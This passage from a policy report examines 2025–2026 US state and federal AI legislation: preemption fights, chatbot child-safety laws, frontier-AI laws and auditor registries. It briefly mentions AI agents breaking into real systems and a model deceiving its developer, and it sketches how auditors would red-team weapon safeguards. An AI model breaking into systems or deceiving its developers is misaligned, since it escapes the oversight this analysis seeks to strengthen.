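The order named only one state law, Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which mainly dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. Before any court ruled, Colorado's legislature replaced it with a law based on notices to consumers, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2026. EPIC complained that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements". The exemption therefore leaves out discrimination by AI systems as well as catastrophic risk. People whom an algorithm turns down for a job rarely become famous victims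 either, and they may never learn the reason.

### Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, put child safety and catastrophic risk in one bill, HB 286. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026) borrowed SB 53's thresholds for computing power, revenue and catastrophic damage. Large developers would have had to publish a public safety plan for catastrophic risks. If they ran a chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users, they would have needed a child protection plan too.

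Both plans had to explain how the company assessed risks, used outside evaluators and responded to incidents. The bill's child-safety rules covered chatbot behaviour that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing a minor's death, injury or severe emotional distress if a person did it. Companies would have reported both kinds of incident to the same state office within 15 days. The fine was up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

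A House committee unanimously approved Utah's HB 286. On 12 February 2026, the White House sent the state Senate's majority leader a memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). Its entire argument was one sentence, which said the administration was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". According to a source cited in Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill*, White House officials had also spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill and had offered no changes that would satisfy them.

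The bill stalled on the House floor. According to *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (Cabrera, 2026), in the same weeks the House passed the Companion Chatbot Safety Act, which Fiefia also presented, and sent it to the Senate. The act would require hourly reminders to minors that a chatbot is not human and crisis resources for suicidal users, and it would ban sexual or self-harm content for minors. The House also unanimously passed a bill requiring large platforms to get a person's consent before their tools create an intimate image of that person.

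The Speaker, Mike Schultz, said the House would "for sure" go ahead with the chatbot bill and would keep studying HB 286. He sympathised with the White House because he thought the state should not tell the federal government what to do on national security. HB 286 did not do that directly, since its duties fell on companies and its definition of catastrophic risk excluded lawful federal activity. But a state office that collected reports about weapons and cyberattacks would have been working on subjects that the federal government regards as its own.

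Parents who had lost children to online harms did not accept the division. Their group, ParentsRISE!, wrote to Utah's leaders in support of HB 286, calling it "the bare minimum" and criticising the White House for refusing to discuss its contents. The bill went well beyond the products that had harmed their families, so their support is some evidence against the worry that parents will stop campaigning once they have a chatbot law. HB 286 was still stalled when the 2026 session ended. Governor Spencer Cox signed nine other AI bills, on subjects that included deepfakes, consumer protection and education, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026).

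### Tennessee's SB 2171

In Tennessee, the White House got a similar bill cut down instead of stopping it. Republican Senator Ken Yager sponsored SB 2171, the Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act. The original version, summarised in BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026), would have required frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for catastrophic risks, and chatbot providers with at least $25 million to publish plans for child safety.

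The two sides disagreed about whether the bill qualified for the child-safety exemption. In *Letter of Opposition*, Bos (2026) argued on behalf of NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, that the catastrophic-risk duties fell "well outside any child safety exception". Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the bill, told a state advisory council that the bill qualified because it dealt with child safety and transparency and did not tell companies how to build models.

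Yager told the Senate Judiciary Committee on 24 March that the bill was "dear to my heart" because it protected children, and described families harmed by companion chatbots. Two weeks later, he asked another committee to remove the bill's duties on frontier models, and said the White House had suggested the change in a phone call that morning. Axios' *White House leans on GOP states over AI rules* quotes him assuring the committee that the bill would regulate "only chatbots" and not a company merely for being a frontier developer.

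StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) reports instead that the bill still covered catastrophic risk but defined it more narrowly. Senators had filed five amendments by 14 April, so the article may describe another version. Yager's explanation is better evidence of his amendment's purpose, although the amendment left some incident-reporting duties in place.

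Despite the concession, the Senate sent SB 2171 back to committee on 15 April. The House passed the companion bill 94 to 0 the next day, as LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026) shows, but the Senate never voted on it, and SB 2171 died when the legislature adjourned on 24 April.

A separate chatbot bill, SB 1700, passed, but only after legislators had replaced its contents. AI Law Wiki described it at the time as a comprehensive chatbot safety law, but the State of Tennessee's *2026 Tracked & Passed Legislation* (2026) lists it as a study. A state commission will examine possible rules for AI and chatbots, including safeguards for minors and suicide-prevention protocols, according to BillTrack50's *TN SB1700* (2026). Tennessee also enacted a narrow restriction that forbids companies to present an AI system as a qualified mental health professional and, according to LexBlog (2026), lets people sue.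 The state finished the session without a frontier law or a general chatbot law.

### Nebraska and other states

Nebraska's LB 1083, by the Republican senator Tanya Storer, began as a bill on AI risk management and transparency. Axios reports that the White House pressed for changes and that legislators narrowed the bill to chatbots. Nebraska enacted its chatbot law through a different bill, LB 1185, which legislators attached to a bill on agricultural data. The combined bill passed 49 to 0 on 10 April, and Governor Jim Pillen signed it a week later. The chatbot law takes effect in July 2027.

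MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* finds the same pattern in several states. Bills on frontier AI in Florida, Utah and Nebraska stalled or changed after federal pressure, while chatbot bills continued. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, thinks legislators increasingly see chatbot rules as the safer choice because of the exemption. In Missouri, a broad AI liability bill drew warnings that the state could lose $900 million in broadband money. In April the Missouri House passed the Taylor Swift Act, which would punish people who share sexual deepfakes.

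Republicans sponsored all the bills that the White House is known to have directly opposed in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska. They had more to lose by defying the president than Democrats in California or New York did. One complained to Axios about "unelected bureaucrats" interfering in state business. The White House said it was eager to work with partners on a national framework, and a source familiar with the discussions said the bills had come up in broader conversations about the president's priorities.

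### The case for one national standard

The administration's main argument is that companies cannot work under 50 sets of rules while competing with China. In its March 2026 framework, it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The argument is stronger for frontier models than for many other products, because developers do not train a separate model for each state. A strict rule in one large state could therefore bind the whole country in practice, though voters elsewhere had no say in it. Republican leaders in Utah also worried that rules on development would drive companies abroad.

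The same argument is weaker against the bills the White House opposed. HB 286 copied California's thresholds, and a company that had already published a safety plan in California could have reused much of it. Both HB 286 and SB 2171 let state officials accept equivalent federal reports in place of state ones. These provisions would have reduced the cost of complying with several state laws, though not the cost of defending lawsuits in several states. The memo to Utah gave no legal or practical reasons, so it is impossible to tell whether the administration had considered these provisions.

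There is also a reasonable case for treating child safety separately, because states have long regulated products sold to children, and a chatbot company can change its settings for one state's minors more easily than it can retrain a model. But chatbot companies also complain about a patchwork of state child safety laws, and Google has asked for federal rules for minors. The exemption probably exists at least as much because of the 2025 votes as because of any principle about which laws belong to the states.

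### The June 2026 offer

In June 2026 the White House offered to accept KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification in return for preemption of state AI laws, and Blackburn led the negotiations for Congress, according to Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws*. In 2025 she had wanted Congress to pass KOSA before preempting state laws, but under this offer the two would pass together.

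White House officials met conservative family groups, an organisation for survivors of sexual violence and, separately, technology companies that reportedly included Apple, Meta, Google and xAI. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the officials wanted a package that could pass both chambers but would not say which bills they supported. Blackburn was running for governor of Tennessee and would have benefited from a legislative victory and the president's endorsement.

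Her spokesperson promised that the deal would not be "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety". The alternative is subject-matter preemption, in which Congress lists the subjects that states may no longer regulate and leaves them the rest. The negotiators were still working on the text, but a deal built around protecting "kids, creators, and communities" would presumably have left states many of their laws on chatbots, likenesses and sexual deepfakes. Duties on frontier developers were the most obvious candidates for the list.

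Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan separately developed the FRONTIER Act. Its Section 9(b) would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53 and HB 286. States could still protect minors, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, set rules for their own purchases and enforce laws that apply to everyone.

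On 19 November Trahan instead proposed floor preemption, under which federal rules set a minimum and states can go further. The table compares what each proposal would mean for the states.

| Proposal | State chatbot laws for children | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Blackburn and Cruz's 2025 moratorium | Allowed unless unduly burdensome | Paused for five years |
| December 2025 executive order | Exempt from the planned federal override | Targets for lawsuits, funding cuts and a federal override |
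| June 2026 package | Probably allowed in large part | Probably overridden, at least in part |
| FRONTIER Act, Section 9(b) | Allowed | No new duties on transparency, audits or incident reports |
| Trahan's November proposal | Allowed | Allowed if more protective than federal law |

### Why the deal stalled

The deal required groups with different aims to accept each other's bills. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* reports that child-safety groups were uncomfortable with overriding state laws, and that White House officials disagreed about how far preemption should go. Stan reported that free-speech groups objected to the package because they already opposed KOSA and age verification. Senate Republican leader John Thune warned that many senators did not want to trample on states' rights.

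The House produced its own child-safety package, the KIDS Act. It combines 12 bills and would require platforms to have "reasonable policies" against harms such as sexual exploitation, and to offer parental controls for AI chatbots. The committee's first version would have stopped states from passing stricter rules on the same subjects, so even Republicans who had made child safety their priority did not always exempt it from limits on state law. After Democrats objected, the committee's leaders agreed in June to let stricter state laws stand, and the House passed the package on 29 June by 267 votes to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

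Senators who supported KOSA wanted a "duty of care", meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming minors. The House bill has no such duty. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor, argued that technology companies would use the House bill to defend themselves against parents' lawsuits. Free-speech groups thought even this bill went too far. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression said it would let officials "reshape the internet as we know it", and the Electronic Frontier Foundation expected it to push companies to check everyone's age.

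Richard Blumenthal had already called the House version "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*, 2026). On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA, sending it to the full Senate (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). It was one of four bills on addictive design and chatbots that the committee advanced that day (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). The two chambers would still have to settle their differences over the duty of care.

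Senators Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin, both on the Judiciary Committee, tried a third route. In June they filed the DEFIANCE Act and a bill on child sexual abuse material as amendments to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. That could have separated the deepfake provisions from the argument over preemption. But the full Senate would have had to take up and adopt the amendments first, and the DEFIANCE Act is still not law.

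By mid-September legislators were more willing to regulate the development of AI, but McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, saw no quick path to a law. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast reported that attempts to override state AI laws had still not produced a statute. In July the Federal Trade Commission had proposed a policy statement that treats a law like Colorado's as preempted where it conflicts with federal regulation, but EPIC replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law. Democrats will control the House from January, which makes it more likely that Congress will set a federal minimum rather than ban stricter state laws.

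### How much child safety displaced

The chatbot bill that advanced in Utah did not necessarily take the place of the frontier bill that stalled there. The White House would very probably have opposed the frontier bill, HB 286, even if Fiefia had never presented a chatbot bill. It opposed state AI regulation in general before it offered any exemption, and the original moratorium would have blocked both kinds of law. The Utah memo also contained no request for a chatbot law in exchange for HB 286.

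Tennessee's record is also hard to explain as a simple trade. Yager gave up the frontier provisions, but the Senate still did not pass what remained. The exemption may have protected chatbot bills from the White House, but it could not protect them from the industry, a crowded calendar or legislators' doubts.

Child safety made it easier for legislators to give way to the White House. Schultz could promise a chatbot bill while setting HB 286 aside, so he did not have to tell parents that the House would do nothing. Yager could drop half his bill and still say that it protected children. Without that option, each would have had to choose openly between defending a frontier bill and abandoning AI safety. Some legislators might then have resisted for longer, although neither Schultz nor Yager has said that he would have.

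The frontier provisions also probably would not have got so far on their own. Fiefia and Yager presented their bills largely as protection for children, and bereaved parents lobbied for the Utah bill. Child safety helped bring rules on catastrophic risk before Republican legislatures that might otherwise have ignored them, and the exemption then let opponents separate the two. The frontier provisions lost mainly because the White House opposed them, and child safety made that opposition easier to carry out.

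The June package would have been much clearer evidence of displacement, because Congress would have traded away state frontier laws for child-safety laws in a single vote. It stalled partly because the child-safety groups it was meant to satisfy did not want that trade.

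## Whether chatbot laws build tools for larger risks

A chatbot law that builds regulatory capacity may leave a state better prepared for catastrophic risk, even if the state passes no frontier law. Until 2026 this was mostly a prediction. California has since put independent audits into its law on children's chatbots and passed two more laws about AI auditors, so there are now statutes to check the prediction against.

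### The case for starting with children

Child-safety campaigners already want some of the same things as people who worry about catastrophic risk, including tests before release and openness about the results. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* argued in late 2025 that popular measures like these could lay the groundwork for wider ones. It cites a poll in which 90% of Americans wanted Congress to prioritize protecting children from AI over growth in the technology industry.

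Danny Weiss, chief advocacy officer at Common Sense Media, compares a chatbot to a child's car seat, which has to pass a test before parents can use it. The first version of AB 1064 would have made AI companies put their products through a safety audit. Weiss preferred it to the "watered-down" bill that Newsom vetoed. He thinks that making companies ask in advance what harm a product could do and how to stop it would have benefits well beyond children. He also credits the campaign with making safety part of a conversation that had been mostly about beating China.

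Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, would rather regulate how companies design their products than regulate harms, because a list of known harms leaves out the ones nobody has thought of yet. She also points out that flattery and persuasion work on adults as well as children.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2024, is glad that legislators take child safety seriously but worries about "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways". He would prefer federal rules that require frontier companies to be open about their safety and security practices and have them audited, with risks to children as one part.

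In California, chatbot reports and frontier reports already go to different offices. Companies will also send summaries of child safety audits to the attorney general, and their auditors will register with the Government Operations Agency. All four offices will learn something about the same few companies, but none of the laws sets up a regular way for the offices to share information.

### Narrow fixes and wider aims

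Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, saw the same opportunity and expected legislators to waste it. In *AI & Child Safety*, written soon after the Raines sued OpenAI, he argued that children would get round age limits and special modes, as they have on other online services. But once such a rule exists, a company can respond to the next death by claiming that the system worked and that the child, the parents or the school got round it. He also feared that narrow fixes would use up the political momentum. The most distressing cases would drop out of the news, and legislators would never reach the broader question of how much influence a persuasive machine should have over anyone who relies on it.

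Leicht predicted that AI companies would support narrow laws for this reason, and to some extent they have. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported in September that technology companies were trying to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products. OpenAI endorsed Adam's Law, although that law is broader than the age limits and parental controls Leicht had in mind.

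Adam's Law also partly supports his point about blame. Only a parent can change the default settings, so after a death a company could point out that a parent had lifted the time limit or turned the chatbot's memory back on. But companies keep their duties under other laws, and a family can still sue for wrongful death.

There is less evidence that narrow laws use up momentum. California's legislature passed SB 243 in 2025 and followed it a year later with a stronger law. But both laws cover the same subject, and Leicht worries that legislators may never move on from it.

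Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has nearly the opposite concern. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *On AI and Children* (2026), he accepts that children's minds are more vulnerable than adults' and that lawmakers' interest in the subject is broadly sensible. But he warns that some political actors exploit its emotional force and the public's confusion about it. Some, he says, are merely self-interested, while others see themselves as fighting AI in general and treat child safety as a useful means to that end.

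Ball's criticism is awkward for the capacity argument, because a campaigner who recommends a chatbot law as groundwork for a frontier law is openly doing something close to what Ball describes. The criticism is weaker if the law would be worth having just to protect children. An audit that uncovers a broken crisis protocol, for example, protects children whatever the auditor does next. A bill that puts duties about weapons under a child-safety title is more open to Ball's criticism, and NetChoice attacked Tennessee's SB 2171 on similar grounds.

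### Risk assessments and audits in Adam's Law

From July 2027, an operator must assess the risks to children before it offers Californians a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. Under the final text in GovBuddy, the operator must summarise its tests for each "covered harm" that a child's use of the chatbot might cause. These harms are physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and illegal discrimination. The operator must also cite the public benchmarks it consulted and, if it relied only on those, justify why it ran no tests of its own. Leicht had warned that developers can train a model to do well on a shallow test. This rule makes that a little harder, and it would be just as useful in assessing any other risk.

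Unlike Weiss's car seat, a chatbot does not have to pass a test. The company assesses its own product, takes reasonable measures against the risks it finds and releases the product without needing the state's approval. It does not have to publish the assessment or send it to anyone.

The assessment also covers only harm that children suffer from using a companion chatbot. It would not cover an adult who used the same model to plan an attack, or a model that the company used only for its own research. One provision comes closer to catastrophic risk by requiring reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to hurt other people, but it does not cover technical help.

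Operators already in the market must have their first independent audit by 1 January 2029, and another every two years. They also need an audit before releasing a major change if their own risk assessment shows that the change increases the danger to children. Auditors can see all the documents they reasonably need, though a company may make them read these on its premises and restrict their notes.

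Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032. SB 53 uses the same revenue threshold for its heaviest duties, so the first companies to go through child safety audits will probably include several that train frontier models. The audits will give their staff some practice at showing safety records to outsiders.

The auditor mainly has to check whether the company has suitable policies and follows them. The audit report must describe the tests the company ran on its safeguards, but the law does not require the auditor to repeat those tests or design new ones. An auditor could probably do much of this work by reading documents and interviewing staff.

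Little of what the auditors learn will reach anyone else. The attorney general gets a summary, can obtain the full report only "for cause" and must keep it confidential. The public gets a high-level summary. The April version of the bill, as the California Senate Appropriations Committee described it, would have required the attorney general to set standards for auditors, publish common failings and emerging risks every year, and give researchers access to anonymised audit data. The committee expected "major" annual costs from the yearly report. The version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in July would also have let the attorney general share full reports with other government agencies for enforcement. Legislators removed all these provisions, including the easiest ways for people who work on other risks to learn from the audits.

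The law relies on the public to report incidents. Each operator must give outsiders a way to report child safety problems to it, and the attorney general must open a channel for consumer complaints by 2028. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must tell a parent where practicable and keep the records for at least three years, but it does not have to tell the state. California officials will therefore often learn about a death from a parent, a lawyer or a journalist, much as they do now.

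### The reports Tennessee would have collected

Tennessee's bill would have given the attorney general more information. In the version described in LegiList's *HB 1898* (2026), companies would have used one system to report both child safety incidents and critical incidents with frontier models within 15 days. Reports would have needed only the date, the reasons the incident qualified and a short description. A single ban on misleading statements would also have covered both kinds of risk.

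The chatbot half of the bill remained after the White House intervened. According to Citizen Portal's *Committee narrows AI bill to child‑safety reporting and transparency; advances to calendar* (2026), a machine-written summary of the April hearing, the bill would still have required large chatbot companies to publish child-safety plans and report incidents to the attorney general within 15 days. They would also have had to post summaries of their risk assessments before deploying new models.

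That last duty would have drawn attention to the model inside the product. The bill defined a child safety risk by how a general-purpose model might behave when a company used it in a chatbot for minors. The company would have had to publish its findings before adding a new model to the chatbot. If Tennessee had passed the bill, a later legislature could have extended the reporting system to frontier models by adding a definition and a penalty. But the attorney general's office would still have needed someone who could judge, for instance, whether a model that deceived its developer was dangerous or only malfunctioning.

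NetChoice complained that the bill would punish "paperwork failures", such as publishing the wrong kind of safety plan or mishandling a third-party audit. LegiList's summary mentions no compulsory audit, only a duty to describe how a company used outside assessors. But NetChoice was right that the bill was about paperwork, since it set no standard for how a chatbot should behave. Chatbot laws need this paperwork if they are to build regulatory capacity, because it is how a state learns what companies are doing.

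A Tennessee bill would have made it a felony to knowingly train AI in ways that might encourage suicide. It never became law, and the state has commissioned two studies, one of which grew out of the bill. TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026) describes that study, which the state's Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations is conducting. The commission's staff plan to interview AI researchers, clinicians, chatbot companies and the attorney general's office, and to finish by January 2027. They will study how the dangers arise from the models themselves and from how people use them. Some of that knowledge would be useful for other risks, but a study gives Tennessee no power to demand a company's records.

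### One registry for AI auditors

On 9 September 2026, the day before he signed Adam's Law, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. OpenAI supported both, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it did not want a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing.

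The first, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, requires the Government Operations Agency to open a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit", which the law defines as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for an AI system or model to comply with state law.

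Adam's Law defines a child safety audit in almost the same words, so those audits will need registered auditors. An audit of a frontier developer would often need one too. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so an auditor checking compliance with that framework would be examining controls that state law requires. A 2025 version of the registry bill, summarised in the California Legislature's *AB 1405*, covered only audits under a state statute and might have left out a voluntary audit of a developer's framework. The final wording covers both kinds of audit, with one registry for their auditors.

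However, California makes only the child safety audit compulsory. A frontier developer can go without an audit, but it will have to hire a registered auditor if it wants one.

Tests of a model's abilities may also fall outside the registry, because a scientist who tests whether a model can help someone make a weapon is examining the model, not the company's controls. SB 813, the other law Newsom signed that day, now uses the same definition of a covered audit as AB 1405. The definition in an earlier draft, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*, also included any assessment of a model under an "advanced safety standard".

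To register, auditors submit a description of their work, certifications and procedures, which the agency publishes with a notice that it does not endorse the auditors. Registration is not a licence, and auditors do not have to pass an exam. They may not audit their own work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months. They must put together a team with any specialised expertise the audit needs and list in their report anything they could not check. The agency can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the registry.

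Under Adam's Law, companies could complete their first child safety audits in 2028 with auditors who are subject only to a general requirement to be independent. The law contains two versions of its audit rules, and the shorter version applies if AB 1405 takes effect by 1 January 2027, as it probably will. That version omits detailed rules on auditors' independence, presumably because AB 1405 has its own. But AB 1405's rules apply to registered auditors, and the registry may not open until the day the first audits are due. The shorter version also omits a requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury, and AB 1405 requires only a signed statement.

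SB 813 sets a higher standard for auditors but gives companies more freedom to avoid them. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to decide by 2028 how to designate "independent verification organizations" with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and models. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These organizations come closest to what a state would need for catastrophic risk, because they are supposed to assess dangers as well as compliance. But no company has to hire one, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes the framework as voluntary.

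Companies may hire auditors anyway in case they are sued. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, SB 813 makes an audit under a recognised standard relevant but not conclusive evidence. This gives companies a reason to invite scrutiny, but it could also help them shift the blame in the way Leicht predicted.

The incidents did not obviously create either auditing law. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the group Fathom as the bill's source and records a committee vote in April 2025, four months before the Raines sued. The version analyzed would have set up a state AI Standards and Safety Commission, adding far more to California's regulatory capacity than a list of criteria would.

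Adam's Law will require some of the world's largest technology companies to pay for child safety audits every two years, which will give auditing firms a reason to train people for this work. A firm that audits mainly chatbots could later audit frontier models. Registered auditors must list the Californian laws they work under, so from 2029 anyone will be able to count how many work under both Adam's Law and SB 53. That count will be a better test of the capacity argument than any evidence available now.

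The table compares what each tool would bring to work on catastrophic risk.

| Tool | Powers | Expertise | Data | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, Adam's Law | The company must assess and mitigate; no state approval | Mostly child safety; test design carries over | Stays with the company | A companion chatbot |
| Audit, Adam's Law | Access to records; attorney general can obtain the report for cause | Checking company procedures carries over | Confidential report, public summary | A company's controls for a chatbot |
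| Plans and incident reports, Tennessee (not enacted) | Fines of up to $50,000 per violation | Legal staff would need technical help | Reports within 15 days, published summaries | A model as used in a chatbot |
| Registry, AB 1405 | Can exclude auditors | Depends on the audit | A list of auditors, not their findings | Controls for any AI system or model |
| Verifiers, SB 813 | None over companies | Assessing risks from AI models | Yearly reports on the verifiers' methods | Any AI system or model |

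### From suicide safeguards to biological weapons

Suppose a firm has spent a year auditing a chatbot company's suicide safeguards, and a frontier developer then asks the firm to assess whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon.

For the chatbot company, the firm read the crisis protocol, checked that employees followed it and reviewed tests in which people pretended to be distressed teenagers. Clinicians helped it judge the replies. Most people could recognise many of the bad replies, such as telling a child to keep suicidal thoughts from their parents. The firm could also compare the tests with records of real conversations.

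A transcript is much less informative about weapons. SB 53 covers "expert-level" help, and the Tennessee bill excluded information already available elsewhere in a similar form. An alarming answer might contain an error that would ruin the attempt, or it might repeat a textbook. The firm would need biologists to judge this. It would probably also need an experiment comparing people who used the model with people who had only a search engine, to measure how much the model added.

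Auditors would also have to consider users who hide what they want. Someone in a crisis usually tells the chatbot what is wrong, but someone who wants a weapon may disguise the request or split it into harmless-looking questions across several accounts. Auditors would therefore have to attack the safeguards deliberately. They would also have to test the model without the chatbot's filters, which give no protection if someone steals the model or reaches it through another product. Adam's Law gives auditors a right to the records needed to audit a companion chatbot, but that right would not extend to the access these tests require.

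The results would need a different standard too. A 9% failure rate in difficult test conversations about self-harm was an improvement for OpenAI. The same rate for serious attempts to get instructions for a weapon would be unacceptable, because one success could kill thousands of people. Publishing the questions that got past the safeguards, as the firm might do for self-harm tests, would also help the next attacker.

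Much of the firm's experience would still be useful. It would know how to check that the company had released the version it tested, that it had kept the records of failed tests, and that the people responsible for safety could delay a launch. It would also have worked under restrictions on notes and copies, which would be essential here. But it would have to learn almost from the beginning how to test for this danger. If the job counted as a covered audit, AB 1405 would oblige the firm to bring in the specialists it lacked.

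### Attorneys general and shared campaigns

Lawyers' experience may carry over more easily than the auditors' data. California's attorney general enforces both SB 53 and Adam's Law, so what the office learns in a chatbot case about training, testing and company records can help it investigate a frontier developer. Attorneys general in other states are gaining similar experience from their lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI.

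Some attorneys general already want tools that go well beyond chatbots for children. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to 13 companies about flattering and delusional chatbots, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They asked the companies to test models before release and accept independent audits that regulators could review. They also asked them to log incidents publicly, protect employees who raised concerns and let outside researchers publish evaluations without the company's approval. Most of these requests could go into a law on frontier AI with little change. Adam's Law includes the audits but not the public log or the researchers' right to publish, and the letter cannot force companies to provide them.

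The attorneys general also asked companies to publish a policy on when they would report threats of violence to the police. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned the killer's account eight months earlier, after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but had not alerted the Canadian police. Court filings allege that ChatGPT helped plan the attack. A company with a procedure for recognising such users and deciding when to report them could also apply it to people who ask about pathogens. Adam's Law does not require such a procedure, since its provisions on imminent threats cover only children who may harm themselves.

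A few advocacy groups work on both kinds of risk. The Secure AI Project and Encode both sponsored SB 53. The Secure AI Project also defended Tennessee's combined bill, according to StateScoop, and Encode supported Adam's Law and asked legislators to strengthen it. Through these groups, the two campaigns share some staff, contacts and drafting experience.

Children's groups that have moved in the other direction are harder to find. Common Sense Media wants safety tests that could help with other dangers. But Weiss also calls age assurance "the linchpin to most regulatory issues when it comes to kids", and checking a user's age would not stop an adult from misusing a model. The bereaved parents who backed Utah's HB 286 are a partial exception, but that bill also protected children, so their support does not show that they would campaign for a frontier law without child protections.

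## Frontier laws before and after AI agents broke into real systems

Until the summer of 2026, legislators who wanted a frontier law could cite no victims and hardly any incidents. California and New York still enacted such laws, and a bill in Illinois was awaiting the governor's signature. Companies then disclosed that their AI agents had broken into real systems, and some politicians who had resisted strong rules on frontier models began to propose them. Comparing the two periods is the best available check on whether AI legislation needs a vivid incident.

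### SB 1047 and its veto

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, eight months before Megan Garcia sued Character.AI. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. It would have barred them from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a weapon and cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. The bill's digest on LegiPlex also describes CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to support safe and equitable AI.

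The bill came from people who worry about catastrophic risk. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, as did several of California's Democrats in Congress. Wiener dropped a proposed state agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue when no harm had yet occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for changes like these, then decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

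Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. But he agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He did not give the lack of an incident as a reason for the veto, although an incident would have made it harder to defend.

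### How an expert report shaped SB 53

Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report draws on empirical research, historical analysis and simulations. It sets out principles, endorses no particular bill, and avoids the most divisive parts of SB 1047, such as the shutdown requirement. Scott Singer, one of the lead writers, stressed how fast the technology was improving and did not claim that the danger was immediate, according to Pasadena Now.

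At that point Wiener's new bill, SB 53, mainly protected whistleblowers and revived CalCompute. His office told reporters it was considering which of the report's recommendations to add. By July the bill required large developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. This sequence is good evidence that the experts influenced the text. The evidence linking SB 243 to Setzer is similar, except that it involves a lawsuit rather than a report.

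The technology industry also influenced SB 53. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying and gave up provisions on safety and liability. In September 2025, they removed requirements for independent audits from both SB 53 and the chatbot bill. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's legislature, says the resulting duties focus largely on public reporting. A developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, but the state does not assess the framework's quality. Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and a violation can cost up to $1 million.

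### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. The bill as passed would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53 and signed it in December, little more than a week after President Trump's order against state AI laws. The final act, described in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), requires developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. It lowers the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

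Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and Anthropic disclosed the first of its break-ins on 30 July. Legislators almost certainly settled the bill's text before the disclosures, because the Illinois legislature normally finishes its work at the end of May. The law takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

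| Bill | Decision | Main duties | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | Vetoed, 29 September 2024 | Safety protocol, ability to shut down, no release at unreasonable risk | Yearly, from 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Signed, 29 September 2025 | Published framework, incident reports, whistleblower protections | None |
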